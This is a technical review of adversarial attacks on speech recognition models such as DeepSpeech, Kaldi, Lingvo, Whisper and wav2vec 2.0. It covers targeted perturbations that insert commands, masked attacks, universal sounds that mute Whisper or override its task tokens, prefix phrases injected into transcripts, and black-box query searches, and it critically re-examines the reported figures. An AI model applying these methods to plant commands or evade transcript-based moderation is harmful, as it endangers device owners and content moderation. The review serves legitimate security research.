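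The formulas are symmetrical, but an untargeted attack is much easier than a targeted one. It only has to make "lock the front door" improbable, whatever the recogniser writes instead, while a targeted attack has to make "unlock the front door" more probable than every other transcript. *MORE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, explaining that many perturbations work for an untargeted attack because many transcripts count as wrong.

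### Carlini and Wagner's attack

In 2017, the best targeted attack on speech recognition, Houdini, could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded like the original. Its inventors concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images. A year later, Carlini and Wagner showed that an attack could target any phrase. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser that outputs a set of character probabilities for each frame of audio, at 50 frames a second.

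Their goal was the quietest perturbation that produces the target exactly:

$$\text{minimise } dB_x(\delta) \quad\text{such that}\quad C(x+\delta) = t$$

Here $C$ is the decoded transcript and $dB_x(\delta)$ the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the speech. Gradient descent can't use this constraint, because a transcript either matches or doesn't, and a near miss has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced it with the CTC loss, which falls smoothly as the target becomes more probable. Minimising the peak directly also caused trouble, since the search tended to oscillate around a solution. They minimised the perturbation's total energy instead and kept the peak under a separate limit $\tau$:

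$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad\text{such that}\quad dB_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the search weights the transcript relative to the noise. The search starts with a large $\tau$. Each time it finds a solution, it lowers $\tau$ and continues from that solution, until it can't find another.

Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on the first 100 recordings in the test set of Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection. For each recording, they picked ten incorrect transcripts at random as targets, excluding any that were too long for the clip. An attempt counted as a success only if the output matched the target exactly. All 1,000 attempts succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, meaning that the perturbation's peak amplitude was about 3% of the speech's.

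The 100% success rate is less informative than the spread of the distortion, because the search could use as much noise as it needed. The 95% interval for distortion ran from −45 dB to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is 18% as high as the speech's, which a listener would probably notice. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Computing one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when ten ran together.

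CTC loss works better for training than for attacks. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but the loss also falls if the "A" becomes even more certain, so the search adds noise to strengthen a letter that is already correct. That noise is wasted, because a targeted attack is "only as strong as its weakest link", as Hugh Zhang wrote in The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018).

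Carlini and Wagner fixed this by taking a finished adversarial example and reading off its alignment $\pi$, the symbol that the network chose at each frame. They then held that alignment fixed and used a loss that stops rewarding a frame once its symbol is in the lead:

$$\ell_i = \max\Big(\max_{s \ne \pi_i} y^i_s - y^i_{\pi_i},\; 0\Big)$$

The paper prints the two terms in reverse order, which would penalise a successful attack, but its explanation makes the intended order clear. Each frame also has its own constant $c_i$, so that a character that is hard to produce doesn't add extra noise to the easier ones.

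The mean distortion fell to −38 dB, meaning the perturbation's peak amplitude was a little over 1% of the speech's. But the fixed alignment guarantees success only against a greedy decoder. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original but did not match the target exactly. That might still be enough for an attacker who wants to introduce only one wrong word.

**Other sources and targets.** The same method made clips of classical music transcribe as sentences, with a mean perturbation of −20 dB, though this took more computation. It could embed 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output, at −18 dB. Silence was the easiest target, as a perturbation below −45 dB was enough to turn any phrase into an empty transcript. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack than short ones. A long recording has many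 sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep those that fit, while a short one requires the attacker to create new sounds.

Carlini and Wagner report that their attack needs full access to the model and that the examples stop working when a loudspeaker plays them to a microphone. Even random noise too faint to affect ordinary speech makes them fail. They could make examples that survived such noise with about 10 dB more distortion, and ones that survived MP3 compression with about 15 dB more.

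The method is still in use. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran it on recordings of 109 English speakers with 16 targets, from "yes" to long tongue-twisters. Their results cover all 109 speakers for the short commands but only 47 for one of the longest sentences. They don't explain the drop, but the most likely reason is that many recordings were too short for the target.

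They also found that speaker-recognition software still matched every altered recording to its speaker when the target was "yes" or "open the door". When the target was one long sentence, the stricter of two programs matched only 44% of the recordings. A perturbation that rewrites a whole sentence evidently changes some of what makes a voice recognisable, which could give the attacker away in a system that also checks who is speaking.

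### Hiding the perturbation under the speech

Schönherr and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both built masking into the search itself, in different ways.

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a widely used toolkit with an older design in which a network scores short speech sounds and a separate search assembles them into words. They computed the hearing thresholds of the original recording once. At every step of computing the perturbation, they made the gradient smaller at frequencies where the perturbation had reached the threshold than at frequencies where it was still below.

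In their tests on 70 newspaper sentences, hiding the perturbation made the attack less accurate. They report word error rate against the *attacker's* text, so a low figure means a successful attack. When the attack did not use hearing thresholds, the error rate was 1.4%, but the perturbation exceeded the thresholds by 11.6 dB on average. When it did use them, the excess fell to 7.0 dB and the error rate rose to 64%.

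Schönherr and colleagues recovered part of the loss by improving the target's timing. Their first version spread the target evenly over the recording. They then used forced alignment, a standard tool that finds where in a recording each sound of a given text fits best, to place the target's sounds where the original already resembled them. This made the attack more accurate and quieter, cutting the error rate to 36% and the excess to 5.5 dB. When the search ran longer and the target had at most about six speech sounds per second, 91% to 98% of attempts produced the target perfectly. A ten-second clip took under two minutes to process.

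The 36% figure comes from a setting that let the perturbation exceed the hearing thresholds by up to 20 dB, so "below the threshold of hearing" is a generous description of these results. When the perturbation had to stay within the thresholds, the average error rate in the same kind of test was above 100%, although the attack still usually succeeded when the search ran longer and there was less text to hide.

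In listening tests, people understood the speech and missed the hidden command, but they could often tell that the sound had been altered when they had the original to compare. Twenty-two non-native English speakers transcribed what they heard through headphones in a soundproof room, and they got 12.6% of the words wrong for both originals and adversarial examples. None of them made out the hidden text, even when the perturbation played by itself. But when 27 listeners rated the quality of clips against the original, they usually scored the original higher. The adversarial version came close in only one of nine comparisons, which used a recording of twittering birds.

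Qin and colleagues did better on this point with a different recogniser, Google's encoder-decoder model Lingvo. They found that minimising the network's loss and the masking penalty together from the start didn't work, because a large perturbation is very hard to push under the masking threshold. They therefore split the search into two stages. The first finds a small perturbation that produces the target, much as Carlini and Wagner did. The second drops the limit on the peak and penalises only what rises above the threshold, increasing the penalty's weight when the attack succeeds and reducing it when the attack fails.

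Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 of their adversarial examples exactly as the attackers intended. On the unmodified recordings, it got the whole sentence right only 58.6% of the time.

Listeners took masked clips for clean ones when they heard them one at a time. In a harder test, they heard two clips and said whether they were identical. They judged 85% of identical pairs to be identical, compared with 76% of pairs with a masked example and 24% of pairs with one of Carlini and Wagner's. The masked perturbations were therefore still detectable, but barely, and listeners got slightly better at detecting them with practice. Like the examples for Kaldi, these work only as files, and none worked even in a simulated room.

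### Whisper and robustness to noise

DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo were trained on fairly narrow collections of speech. Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of varied audio and transcribes speech well despite accents, poor recordings and background noise. This gives some reason to hope that it would also resist deliberate attacks.

In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ruined Whisper's transcripts, or made it write a sentence of their choice, with perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 to 45 dB. At 35 dB, the perturbation has about one three-thousandth of the energy of the speech, and at 45 dB about one thirty-thousandth. They also found a simpler attack for languages other than English. Everything Whisper writes depends on the language token at the start, so an attacker who changes that token can spoil the whole transcript.

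Gao and colleagues later used the untargeted PGD attack from Olivier and Raj's paper to attack 500 recordings from the LibriSpeech audiobook set. Without an attack, every size of Whisper had a word error rate below 7%.

| Whisper model | WER under PGD at 35 dB | WER under PGD at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|
| tiny | 93% | 96% |
| base | 89% | 94% |
| small | 75% | 86% |
| medium | 65% | 79% |
| large | 33% | 48% |

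A rough calculation shows why a recogniser's resistance to random noise is a poor guide to these perturbation levels. Suppose that the loss is linear near the original recording. A perturbation along the gradient then has the largest possible effect for its size. Random noise of the same size lies almost entirely in directions that don't change the loss, so its typical effect is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. For a two-second recording, that is $\sqrt{32{,}000} \approx 179$, or 45 dB. On this estimate, an attack at 35 dB has the same effect as white noise at −10 dB, which has ten times the energy of the speech. A recogniser could therefore withstand noise far louder than anything in a normal test and still fail under the attack. The estimate is only approximate, because Carlini and Wagner found that the loss is quite nonlinear even over short distances,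 but random noise does have to be much louder than an attack to have the same effect.

Robustness to noise and robustness to attack are related. The larger Whisper models, which make fewer errors on ordinary speech, were also more resistant to attack. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested the link more directly by training four recogniser designs in three ways: on unaltered recordings, with changes of speed only, and with changes of speed plus background noise and echo. Training with noise improved performance on noisy speech and also made the models more resistant to attacks. Robustness to noise therefore seems useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that any of them is safe.

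The 33% for Whisper large is partly due to a weaker attack. Gao and colleagues' own attack reached 54% under the same loudness limit, so the model is less resistant than the lower figure suggests.

### Faster and stronger versions

PGD needs many gradients. The fast gradient sign method needs one:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every sample by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss on the true transcript. This often works on images. Carlini and Wagner found that when they attacked DeepSpeech with a single step towards a chosen phrase, the loss fell quickly at first but levelled off while still too high to produce the phrase. A single step could still cause untargeted errors, though with more distortion than an iterative search needs.

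In *Decoding Deception*, Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) tried single-step attacks on newer models, including a distilled version of Whisper large-v3, a smaller model trained to imitate the full one. An example took under ten seconds to compute, compared with about two minutes for Olivier and Raj's untargeted method. At 35 dB, the distilled model's word error rate rose from 2.1% to 2.8%, and that of Whisper tiny from 5.60% to 5.66%. These results don't support the paper's description of perturbations at 35 dB as "subtle yet impactful". The distilled model's rate was still only 6.4% at 19 dB and reached 38% at 11 dB, where the noise is no longer subtle.

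The noise was probably louder than reported. A step ten times as large should lower the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 dB, but the reported figures fall by only 9.5 dB. The same word error rate for wav2vec 2.0, 31.38%, is listed with both 26 dB and 6 dB. If the step sizes are right, the strongest attack on wav2vec 2.0 was at about 6 dB, not the reported 22 dB. The attack on Whisper altered the spectrogram rather than the waveform, and someone who controls only the sound can't do that directly.

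Iterative attacks on the distilled model worked better. Aravindhan G and colleagues give examples in which "call 911" became "call 999" at 31 dB and "open Youtube" became "uninstall Youtube" at 22 dB. Replacing a whole sentence with an unrelated command took 15 to 18 dB and sometimes produced garbled text. Each attack took five to ten minutes. These individual examples don't give a success rate, but they fit the general pattern that small edits to a transcript need less distortion, even when they change the meaning a great deal.

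Other researchers keep the many steps but improve the direction of each one. MI-FGSM averages each gradient with earlier ones so that the search doesn't zigzag, and VMI-FGSM also samples gradients at nearby points. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports word error rates on Whisper small of 61% for PGD, 78% for MI-FGSM and 79% for VMI-FGSM. Gao and colleagues found almost no difference on the same model, with all three between 73% and 76% at 35 dB. The ranking apparently depends on the settings, so an attack reported to outperform PGD may have been compared with a badly tuned version of it.

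Liao and colleagues' own attack changes features of the speech rather than adding a sound to the recording. A separate network, WavLM, converts the speech into a sequence of these features, which describe it at a higher level than individual samples. The attack changes them by at most a tenth of their overall size, and a vocoder, a network that generates speech from features, turns the result back into audio. To choose the changes, the attack backpropagates through the recogniser and the vocoder, with penalties on jitter and high-pitched energy to discourage unnatural results.

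This attack gave an undefended Whisper small a word error rate of 75%, no better than the best attacks on the waveform. Its advantage is that it gets past defences that expect added noise. Because the vocoder regenerates the whole waveform, a signal-to-noise ratio means little here, and only listeners can judge whether the speech still sounds like the same person saying the same words.

### Transcripts that don't stop

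An encoder-decoder recogniser produces one token at a time, so a longer transcript takes longer to compute. In 2023, the SlothSpeech attack exploited this by making the token that ends the transcript less likely. Gao and colleagues' MORE attack aims to make the transcript both wrong and very long.

The two aims interfere with each other when pursued together, because almost every token contributes to the gradient for wrong text, while the gradient for length comes mainly from the end token. MORE therefore starts with ordinary steps that make the true transcript less likely, then switches to length. In the second stage, it lowers the probability of the end token and raises that of the most likely alternative. It also sets a new target, which is the model's current output without the end token, repeated twice. After a fixed number of steps, it doubles the text again. The target grows gradually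 because aiming for a very long transcript at once makes the search unstable. The attack uses repetition because language models already tend to fall into loops, as each repetition in the context makes the next one more likely.

At 35 dB on LibriSpeech, MORE lengthened the average transcript from 22 tokens to between 214 and 301, depending on the model, while SlothSpeech lengthened it to between 80 and 156. For a recording of a sentence about printers' type, MORE caused Whisper to output "and her voice" more than a hundred times.

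Gao and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see what each one did. On LJ-Speech, a set of recordings by a single reader, the full attack on Whisper tiny produced transcripts of 297 tokens and a word error rate of 91%. Removing the doubling shortened the transcripts to 121 tokens. The doubling alone still produced 270 tokens, but the word error rate was 7%, which they call a complete failure to reduce accuracy.

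That verdict depends on how Gao and colleagues scored the transcripts. They cut each one to the length of the reference before counting errors, and capped the word error rate at 100%. A transcript that starts correctly and then repeats itself for another 250 tokens therefore gets an error rate near zero. The standard formula would count the repetitions as insertions and give a rate well over 1,000%. Cutting the text makes sense for checking whether the opening words are right, but it hides the repetition, which a reader would notice first.

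Because the fault is so obvious, MORE is better suited to wasting a provider's computing time or making live captions fall behind than to deceiving anyone. Gao and colleagues suggest software that detects loops during decoding, which should be easy because the pattern is so regular. *Never Stop Speaking* (August 2026) applies the idea behind MORE to language models that take speech as input. It reports that its perturbations still work with a little added random noise, but gradually lose their effect as the noise approaches the size of the perturbation.

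## Perturbations for any speech, including speech not yet spoken

An attack computed for a finished recording comes too late for live speech. By the time the attacker has heard all of "lock the front door" and computed a perturbation, the recogniser has already transcribed the sentence. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) needed at least three seconds to compute a PGD perturbation for two seconds of speech. A faster computer would not solve the problem, because even an instant result would fit words the speaker had already said.

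The attacker can instead prepare one sound in advance that works on almost anything people say, or listen to the start of a sentence and play a sound likely to disrupt whatever comes next.

### One sound for many utterances

To compute a universal perturbation $v$ of this kind, the attacker replaces the loss on a single recording with the average loss over $J$ recordings $x_j$ and their transcripts $y_j$:

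$$\max_{\|v\| \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} L(x_j + v,\, y_j)$$

Each recording contributes a gradient. The parts of these gradients that depend on particular words tend to cancel out, while the parts that many recordings share add up. The resulting perturbation is usually weaker against any one recording than a perturbation made for that recording, but it also works on speech the attacker has never heard.

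In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) used a slightly different method to reach the same goal. They added the current $v$ to each recording in turn. If the transcript was still close to the original, they searched for the smallest extra sound that would make it substantially different, added that sound to $v$, and clipped the sum to the loudness limit. They repeated this until $v$ worked on enough recordings outside the training set.

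An attack counted as a success only if it changed at least half of the characters in the transcript. A nine-second sound built from 5,000 recordings succeeded against DeepSpeech on 89% of new recordings when its peak was 32 dB below that of the speech, or about 2.5% of the speech's peak amplitude. At −42 dB it still succeeded on 56%. The average character error rate at −32 dB was 111%, so some of the garbled transcripts must have been longer than the originals.

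The same sound succeeded on 42% of recordings with a different recogniser, based on WaveNet, and on 63% when it was slightly louder. Against DeepSpeech, random noise with the same peak amplitude did far less damage than the universal sound. Neekhara and colleagues don't give that comparison for the WaveNet recogniser, so ordinary sensitivity to noise may account for part of the 63%.

### Silencing Whisper

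A sound that has to lie on top of the speech must still start at roughly the right time and last as long as the speaker talks. The 0.64-second sound that leaves Whisper's transcript empty avoids this by coming before the first word. Raina and colleagues computed it by maximising the probability that Whisper's first token is the one that ends the transcript:

$$\max_{\|a\|_\infty \le 0.02} \; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \log P\big(y_1 = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x_j\big)$$

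Here $a \oplus x_j$ is recording $x_j$ with the sound $a$ placed in front of it. The limit of 0.02 assumes a maximum sample value of 1, so no sample in $a$ exceeds about 655 on the 16-bit scale. The attacker has only 10,240 numbers to choose, which leaves little room to overfit the training recordings. Computing them took between half an hour and eight and a half hours on one graphics processor, depending on model size.

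Raina and colleagues made a separate sound for each of eight models: the tiny, base, small and medium versions of Whisper, in English-only and multilingual form. They tested each sound on 2,939 audiobook utterances. The share of utterances that produced an empty transcript ranged from 97.8% for multilingual medium to 99.7% for English-only tiny, and the average transcript shrank from about 18 words to less than one. Whisper has a check for segments without speech, but it never triggered, so the sounds must have worked through the end token.

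The attack failed mainly on longer utterances. The few that Whisper tiny still transcribed had averaged 75 words without the attack, compared with 18 for the rest, and the attack still cut them to 11 words, almost entirely by deletion. For medium, the surviving transcripts fell from 43 words to 25. Measured by its gradient, tiny's first token was about 170 times as sensitive to the added sound as to the speech when the attack worked, but about twice as sensitive to the speech as to the sound when it failed.

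Part of the reason may be that Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. At the average pace of these recordings, 75 words take about 26 seconds, so some of the recordings on which the attack failed probably ran into a second segment that didn't contain the sound. This can't explain the failures on shorter recordings with the medium model. But it suggests that one burst at the start of an hour-long meeting would suppress the transcript for only the first 30 seconds.

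Without further training, the sounds also silenced at least 92% of utterances from other English speech, including TED talks, BBC television and volunteers' home recordings. They were less reliable when the multilingual models translated foreign speech into English. The sound for the tiny model still silenced at least 94% of utterances, but the sound for the medium model silenced only 11% of French utterances and 51% of German ones.

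In six pairings of multilingual models of different sizes, a sound made for one model never silenced the other. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end token having no real pronunciation. Each model represents a token as a list of numbers, and words that people say have similar neighbours in every model ("boy" is always near "boys"). The end token's neighbours are "Male" and "Pro" in the tiny model, but "Everyone" and "sound" in the medium one.

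The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. By the paper's measure, the end token's position differs no more between multilingual tiny and medium than an ordinary word's does. Transfer between those two models should therefore be possible, but its success rate was also zero. Training one sound on several models helped only a little. A sound trained on three English-only models silenced tiny and base almost every time but never silenced small. An attacker therefore has to know which version of Whisper is running, though anyone can download all of them.

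The original sound was louder and longer than necessary for small models. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, lowered the limit to 0.005, which is 12 dB quieter, and still silenced 80% of utterances on English-only tiny and 95% on English-only small. Shortening the sound to 0.4 seconds also worked. They ran most settings only once and didn't test the larger models, where Raina and colleagues had found that shorter sounds lose their effect sooner.

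### Changing the task or the text

A sound can also imitate control tokens other than the end token. An operator uses a token to set Whisper to transcribe or translate, and the attacker can't access that token. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) overrode the setting through the audio. They ran Whisper medium in translation mode on non-English speech and saved its English output. Then they searched for a sound that, when played before the speech, made the same output as likely as possible in transcription mode.

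With the muting attack's limits of 0.64 seconds and an amplitude of 0.02, 43% of French utterances came out in English. Raising the amplitude limit tenfold increased this to 62%. A five-second sound with an amplitude limit of 2.0 reached 98%, but that was effectively no limit, since samples in an ordinary recording can't exceed 1. People would notice five seconds of loud noise, so the results from the shorter, quieter sounds are more relevant to a hidden attack.

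Almost every utterance came out entirely in English or entirely in French, and a stronger sound only increased the number that switched. The strongest setting also switched more than 95% of German, Russian and Korean utterances, but the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. For Russian, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack, apparently because Whisper was transcribing the attack sound itself as those words.

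In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) set out to produce that side effect. They computed opening sounds about a second long for 13 openly available models, including CTC recognisers, which have no end token or task token to imitate. One kind adds a chosen phrase before the real transcript and worked 97.6% of the time. Another replaces the whole transcript with a chosen text, whatever the person says, and worked 93.4% of the time. A third, meant only to cause errors, pushes the encoder's internal representation away from its normal value. It produced a WER of 118%.

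The added phrase seems the most dangerous of these for a cascaded system. The rest of the transcript is correct, so neither a reader nor a language model gets an obvious sign that the first clause is wrong. Liu and colleagues also shaped the sounds to resemble notification tones, car horns or ventilation noise, which people would hear but wouldn't connect with the transcript.

They call the attack "truly synchronization-free", which overstates it slightly. The attacker doesn't have to match the sound to any word, but the sound has to come first in the recogniser's input. Wong and Shen found that the muting sound also worked best at the start and less well when they inserted it up to a second later.

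Universal perturbations can also target language models that take audio directly. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) does this by attacking the models' speech encoder.

### Forecasting the perturbation

A fixed sound can't adapt to the speaker. Chiquier and colleagues designed Neural Voice Camouflage to do so in real time. Predicting the next half-second of someone's speech in enough detail to attack it is hopeless, because there are too many things the person might say. They trained a network $g_\theta$ to predict the *perturbation* instead, a single sound that would do damage across the likely continuations:

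$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(x_t + g_\theta(x_{t-r-\delta}),\; y_t\big)\Big]$$

The network receives the two seconds of speech ending at time $t-r-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the time allowed for recording, computing and playback, and $r$ is the length of the new sound. In the main setup, $\delta$ and $r$ were each half a second. The slow optimisation happens during training, so in use the network takes 14 milliseconds to produce each half-second of sound.

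The attack by Chiquier and colleagues, which doesn't need to know the upcoming speech, raised DeepSpeech's WER from 11.3% to 80.2% with a perturbation that peaked 42 dB below the speech. PGD computed on past speech and played over later speech reached only 20.5%, and white noise of the same amplitude reached 12.8%. PGD reached 100.9% when it had the whole recording in advance, so not knowing the future speech made the attack weaker. When they played the perturbation made for one speaker over another, the WER fell to 35.0%. Much of the effect therefore came from adapting to the speaker, but part of it carried over to other speakers.

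The attack disrupted long words most easily. The recognizer almost never transcribed "remembered" correctly, but it mostly got common short words such as "the" and "they" right. People who transcribed the same audio made only 4% more errors with the attack than without it, and Chiquier and colleagues compare the sound to a quiet air conditioner. They also recorded the attack in real rooms, but for those recordings they give only sample transcripts and no error rate.

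### Adding a language model's guess

Xie and colleagues based their attack, the Semantic Gambit, on the observation that words are easier to predict than sound. An attacker who has heard only the start of an utterance can use anything computed from it, including a guess at the rest.

The attacker listens to one to four seconds of speech, which the target recogniser transcribes. Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, then predicts up to 15 more tokens, about three seconds of speech. For example, it might continue "please lock the" with "front door before you go to bed". A generator network combines features of the audio with the transcript and the predicted text, and outputs a three-second perturbation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. The generator is trained to maximise the CTC loss of the target, here the large version of wav2vec 2.0.

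At its most effective, the attack raised pooled WER from 2.05% to 35.63% after one second of listening. The perturbation covers only three seconds, so WER within that window was much higher. Median WER was 93% for utterances of 6 to 15 words and 27% for longer ones. All the experiments used audio files, with no loudspeaker or human listeners.

That result assumes no delay between listening and playing, which isn't possible with this system. Xie and colleagues measured 564 to 729 milliseconds for the full pipeline on a data-centre graphics processor, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. They also tested delays of half a second and one second. Averaged over the four listening times, the WERs were:

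| Attack | No delay | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Same generator without text | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage, rebuilt | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Generator given the real words | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| PGD with the whole recording | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

At a realistic delay, the language model adds two or three percentage points rather than twelve. After one second of listening and a one-second delay, the Semantic Gambit reached 18.9%. The universal perturbation reached 17.2% without listening, a language model or real-time computation. A faster language model would recover some of the loss, so the limitation is more in the current system than in the approach.

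The claim of a threefold improvement over the best earlier streaming attack is also overstated. It compares the new attack with the rebuilt Neural Voice Camouflage, which did worse than the universal perturbation in all twelve settings. The largest improvement over the universal perturbation is about twofold.

### The comparison with full access

With no delay, the Semantic Gambit did more damage than PGD at every listening time, although PGD had the entire recording and the correct transcript. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model makes up for what the attacker can't hear.

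An attacker with the whole recording could also run the Semantic Gambit, so the best full-access attack in this setting must reach at least 35.63%. The PGD search reached only 17.01% in the same setting, well short of what was possible.

According to the appendix, the PGD search took 40 steps for each recording, whereas the generator went through about 28,500 training recordings four times. Results elsewhere also suggest that PGD was underperforming. Chiquier and colleagues report that offline PGD raised the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser to 94.5%, with a perturbation that was probably quieter than 20 dB. They attacked whole utterances, so their figure isn't directly comparable with Xie and colleagues' figure. But the three-second window applied to all the attacks Xie and colleagues tested, so it can't explain why PGD did half as well as the Semantic Gambit.

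Ten steps were enough to ruin DeepSpeech's transcripts in the earlier work, so too few steps may not be the whole reason. PGD might also have kept raising the loss on words that were already wrong, which adds no new errors. A stronger search is needed to measure how much an attacker loses by not hearing the speech in advance.

Another test raises doubts about what the language model contributes. Xie and colleagues trained a version of the generator that received the recogniser's transcript of the coming three seconds instead of the language model's guess. It did worse than the version given the guess in nine of twelve settings. They accept that the advantage doesn't depend on the guess being right, and attribute it to the presence of text. But removing the text or replacing it with the real words can't show whether the guess needs to be plausible. Feeding the generator unrelated sentences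 would test this better.

Chance differences between training runs may also affect the results. The confidence intervals cover variation between utterances, not between training runs, and the results vary erratically across settings. For example, with half a second of delay after one second of listening, the generator without text outperformed the full system, 19.6% to 16.3%. A modest change to the generator's design cut the best result from 35.6% to 19.7%.

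The effect on other recognisers depended on their design. Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised the WER of HuBERT, a CTC recogniser with similar training, from 2% to as much as 19%. HuBERT's WER averaged 11.3% over all settings, compared with 8.5% for the universal perturbation. On Whisper small, four attacks made with CTC recognisers all left the WER within about 1.5 points of its normal 4%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's architecture, which is plausible. Whisper is still not safe, because attacks computed directly on Whisper small ruin most of its transcript at much lower noise levels.

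### Keeping conversations from being transcribed

Chiquier and colleagues developed their method to protect people from devices that listen in, and Raina and colleagues suggest the same use for the muting sound. *VSMask* (2023) adapts real-time forecasting to protect live speech from voice cloning.

Using perturbations to keep a conversation private is harder than using them to slip one false sentence into a transcript. The attacker needs to succeed only once against a known recogniser, while someone who wants privacy has to succeed throughout the conversation, against a recogniser they probably can't identify. The eavesdropper can also keep the recording and try other recognisers on it, including ones that don't exist yet.

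The results on unfamiliar models are discouraging by this standard. The muting sound had no effect on other sizes of Whisper, so an eavesdropper could defeat it by switching from Whisper tiny to Whisper small. Neural Voice Camouflage raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 from 3.8% to only 28.0%, which leaves most of a conversation readable. Chiquier and colleagues warn that people may rely on the method where it doesn't work, and note that they haven't tested it on other languages or on people with speech impediments.

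The muting sound is better suited to getting hate speech past moderation software that checks transcripts, a use that worries Raina and colleagues. The person who uploads a video controls every sample of the audio and can try again if the first version fails.

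## Attacks on recognisers the attacker cannot inspect

Companies that sell transcription usually keep their models private. An attacker who wants such a service to output "unlock the front door" therefore can't compute a gradient and has to work with whatever information the service provides.

Some services return a probability for each possible transcript. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a recogniser that hears "lock" and returns "lock" at 90%, "look" at 7% and "lokk" at 3%. If a small change to the sound lowers the probability of "lock" to 88%, the attacker knows that the change helped. A service that returns only the transcript would return "lock" both times, so the attacker would learn nothing until the text changed. In the hardest case, the attacker can't send any test recordings. Researchers call all three cases black-box, although the attacker gets far more information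 in the first than in the last.

### Searching by trial and error

An attacker who can see probabilities can estimate the gradient by measuring it. They raise one sample of the recording slightly, then lower it slightly, and compare the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h\,e_i) - f(x - h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the score, $h$ a small number, and $e_i$ a signal that is zero everywhere except at sample $i$. This takes two queries per sample, or 64,000 for one gradient of a two-second recording, and PGD needs tens or hundreds of gradients. Attackers therefore estimate only part of the gradient at a time or use an evolutionary search. The search makes many altered copies of a recording, keeps the ones that score best, and combines and varies them to make the next generation.

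These attacks still require many queries. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early targeted attack of this kind, by Taori and colleagues, needed about 300,000 queries and had a success rate of about 40%. With two-second clips, that is about a week of audio for one adversarial example.

Estimating gradients from transcripts alone works badly, because a tiny change to one audio sample almost never changes the text. Aravindhan G and colleagues tried it on Whisper by converting each transcript into numbers that represent its meaning and measuring how much those numbers changed. They reached a WER of 50%, but at an SNR of 1.5 to 4 dB. At 3 dB, the perturbation has half the energy of the speech, and ordinary noise that loud would cause many errors too.

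Other searches do better with transcripts. Occam is a targeted attack that divides the recording into segments and works on them separately. It needs about 10,000 queries, and Fang and colleagues list its success rate as 100% on both open models and online services.

### GATAS

Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, searched for pronunciations instead of noise. Their method, GATAS, is untargeted and needs only transcripts. It has a speech synthesiser read a sentence and changes how the synthesiser pronounces each phoneme, or basic speech sound. The synthesiser represents a phoneme as a list of 512 numbers, $h_i$, which GATAS blends with a random list $n_i$:

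$$h'_i = (1-\kappa_i)\,h_i + \kappa_i\,n_i$$

Each phoneme has a weight $\kappa_i$ from 0 (the normal pronunciation) to 1 (fully random). A sentence of 30 phonemes therefore has only 30 weights to search, compared with tens of thousands of samples in a waveform. The attack uses an evolutionary search for weights that remove content words from the transcript but keep the audio close to the original.

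GATAS changed Whisper tiny's transcript for 98 of 100 short sentences, using an average of 5,067 queries and under four minutes per sentence. In one case, "a grand season for hikes" became "a grand Caesar for Heiks". As with the vocoder attack, SNR is of little use for judging this attack. Ten listeners rated the sound quality of the altered clips at 4.81 out of 5, compared with 4.92 for unaltered synthetic speech and 3.73 for PGD clips.

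The 98% success rate includes every run that changed the transcript at all. The search stops early if at least half of the content words are gone and the audio still sounds good, but a run that used all 10,000 queries without meeting those conditions could also count as a success. On a measure of change in meaning, GATAS's transcripts averaged 0.44 and PGD's 0.87. The paper treats the lower figure as better, which makes sense for a testing tool that looks for realistic near misses, but an attacker would usually want the higher one.

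The listening test is also limited because listeners rated how clear and coherent the clips were but didn't write down the words. GATAS alters pronunciation, so when Whisper transcribes "a pound of sugar" as "a town of Shubber", a person might also hear something odd in "sugar" that explains the error. If so, the clip is closer to mumbled speech than to an adversarial example.

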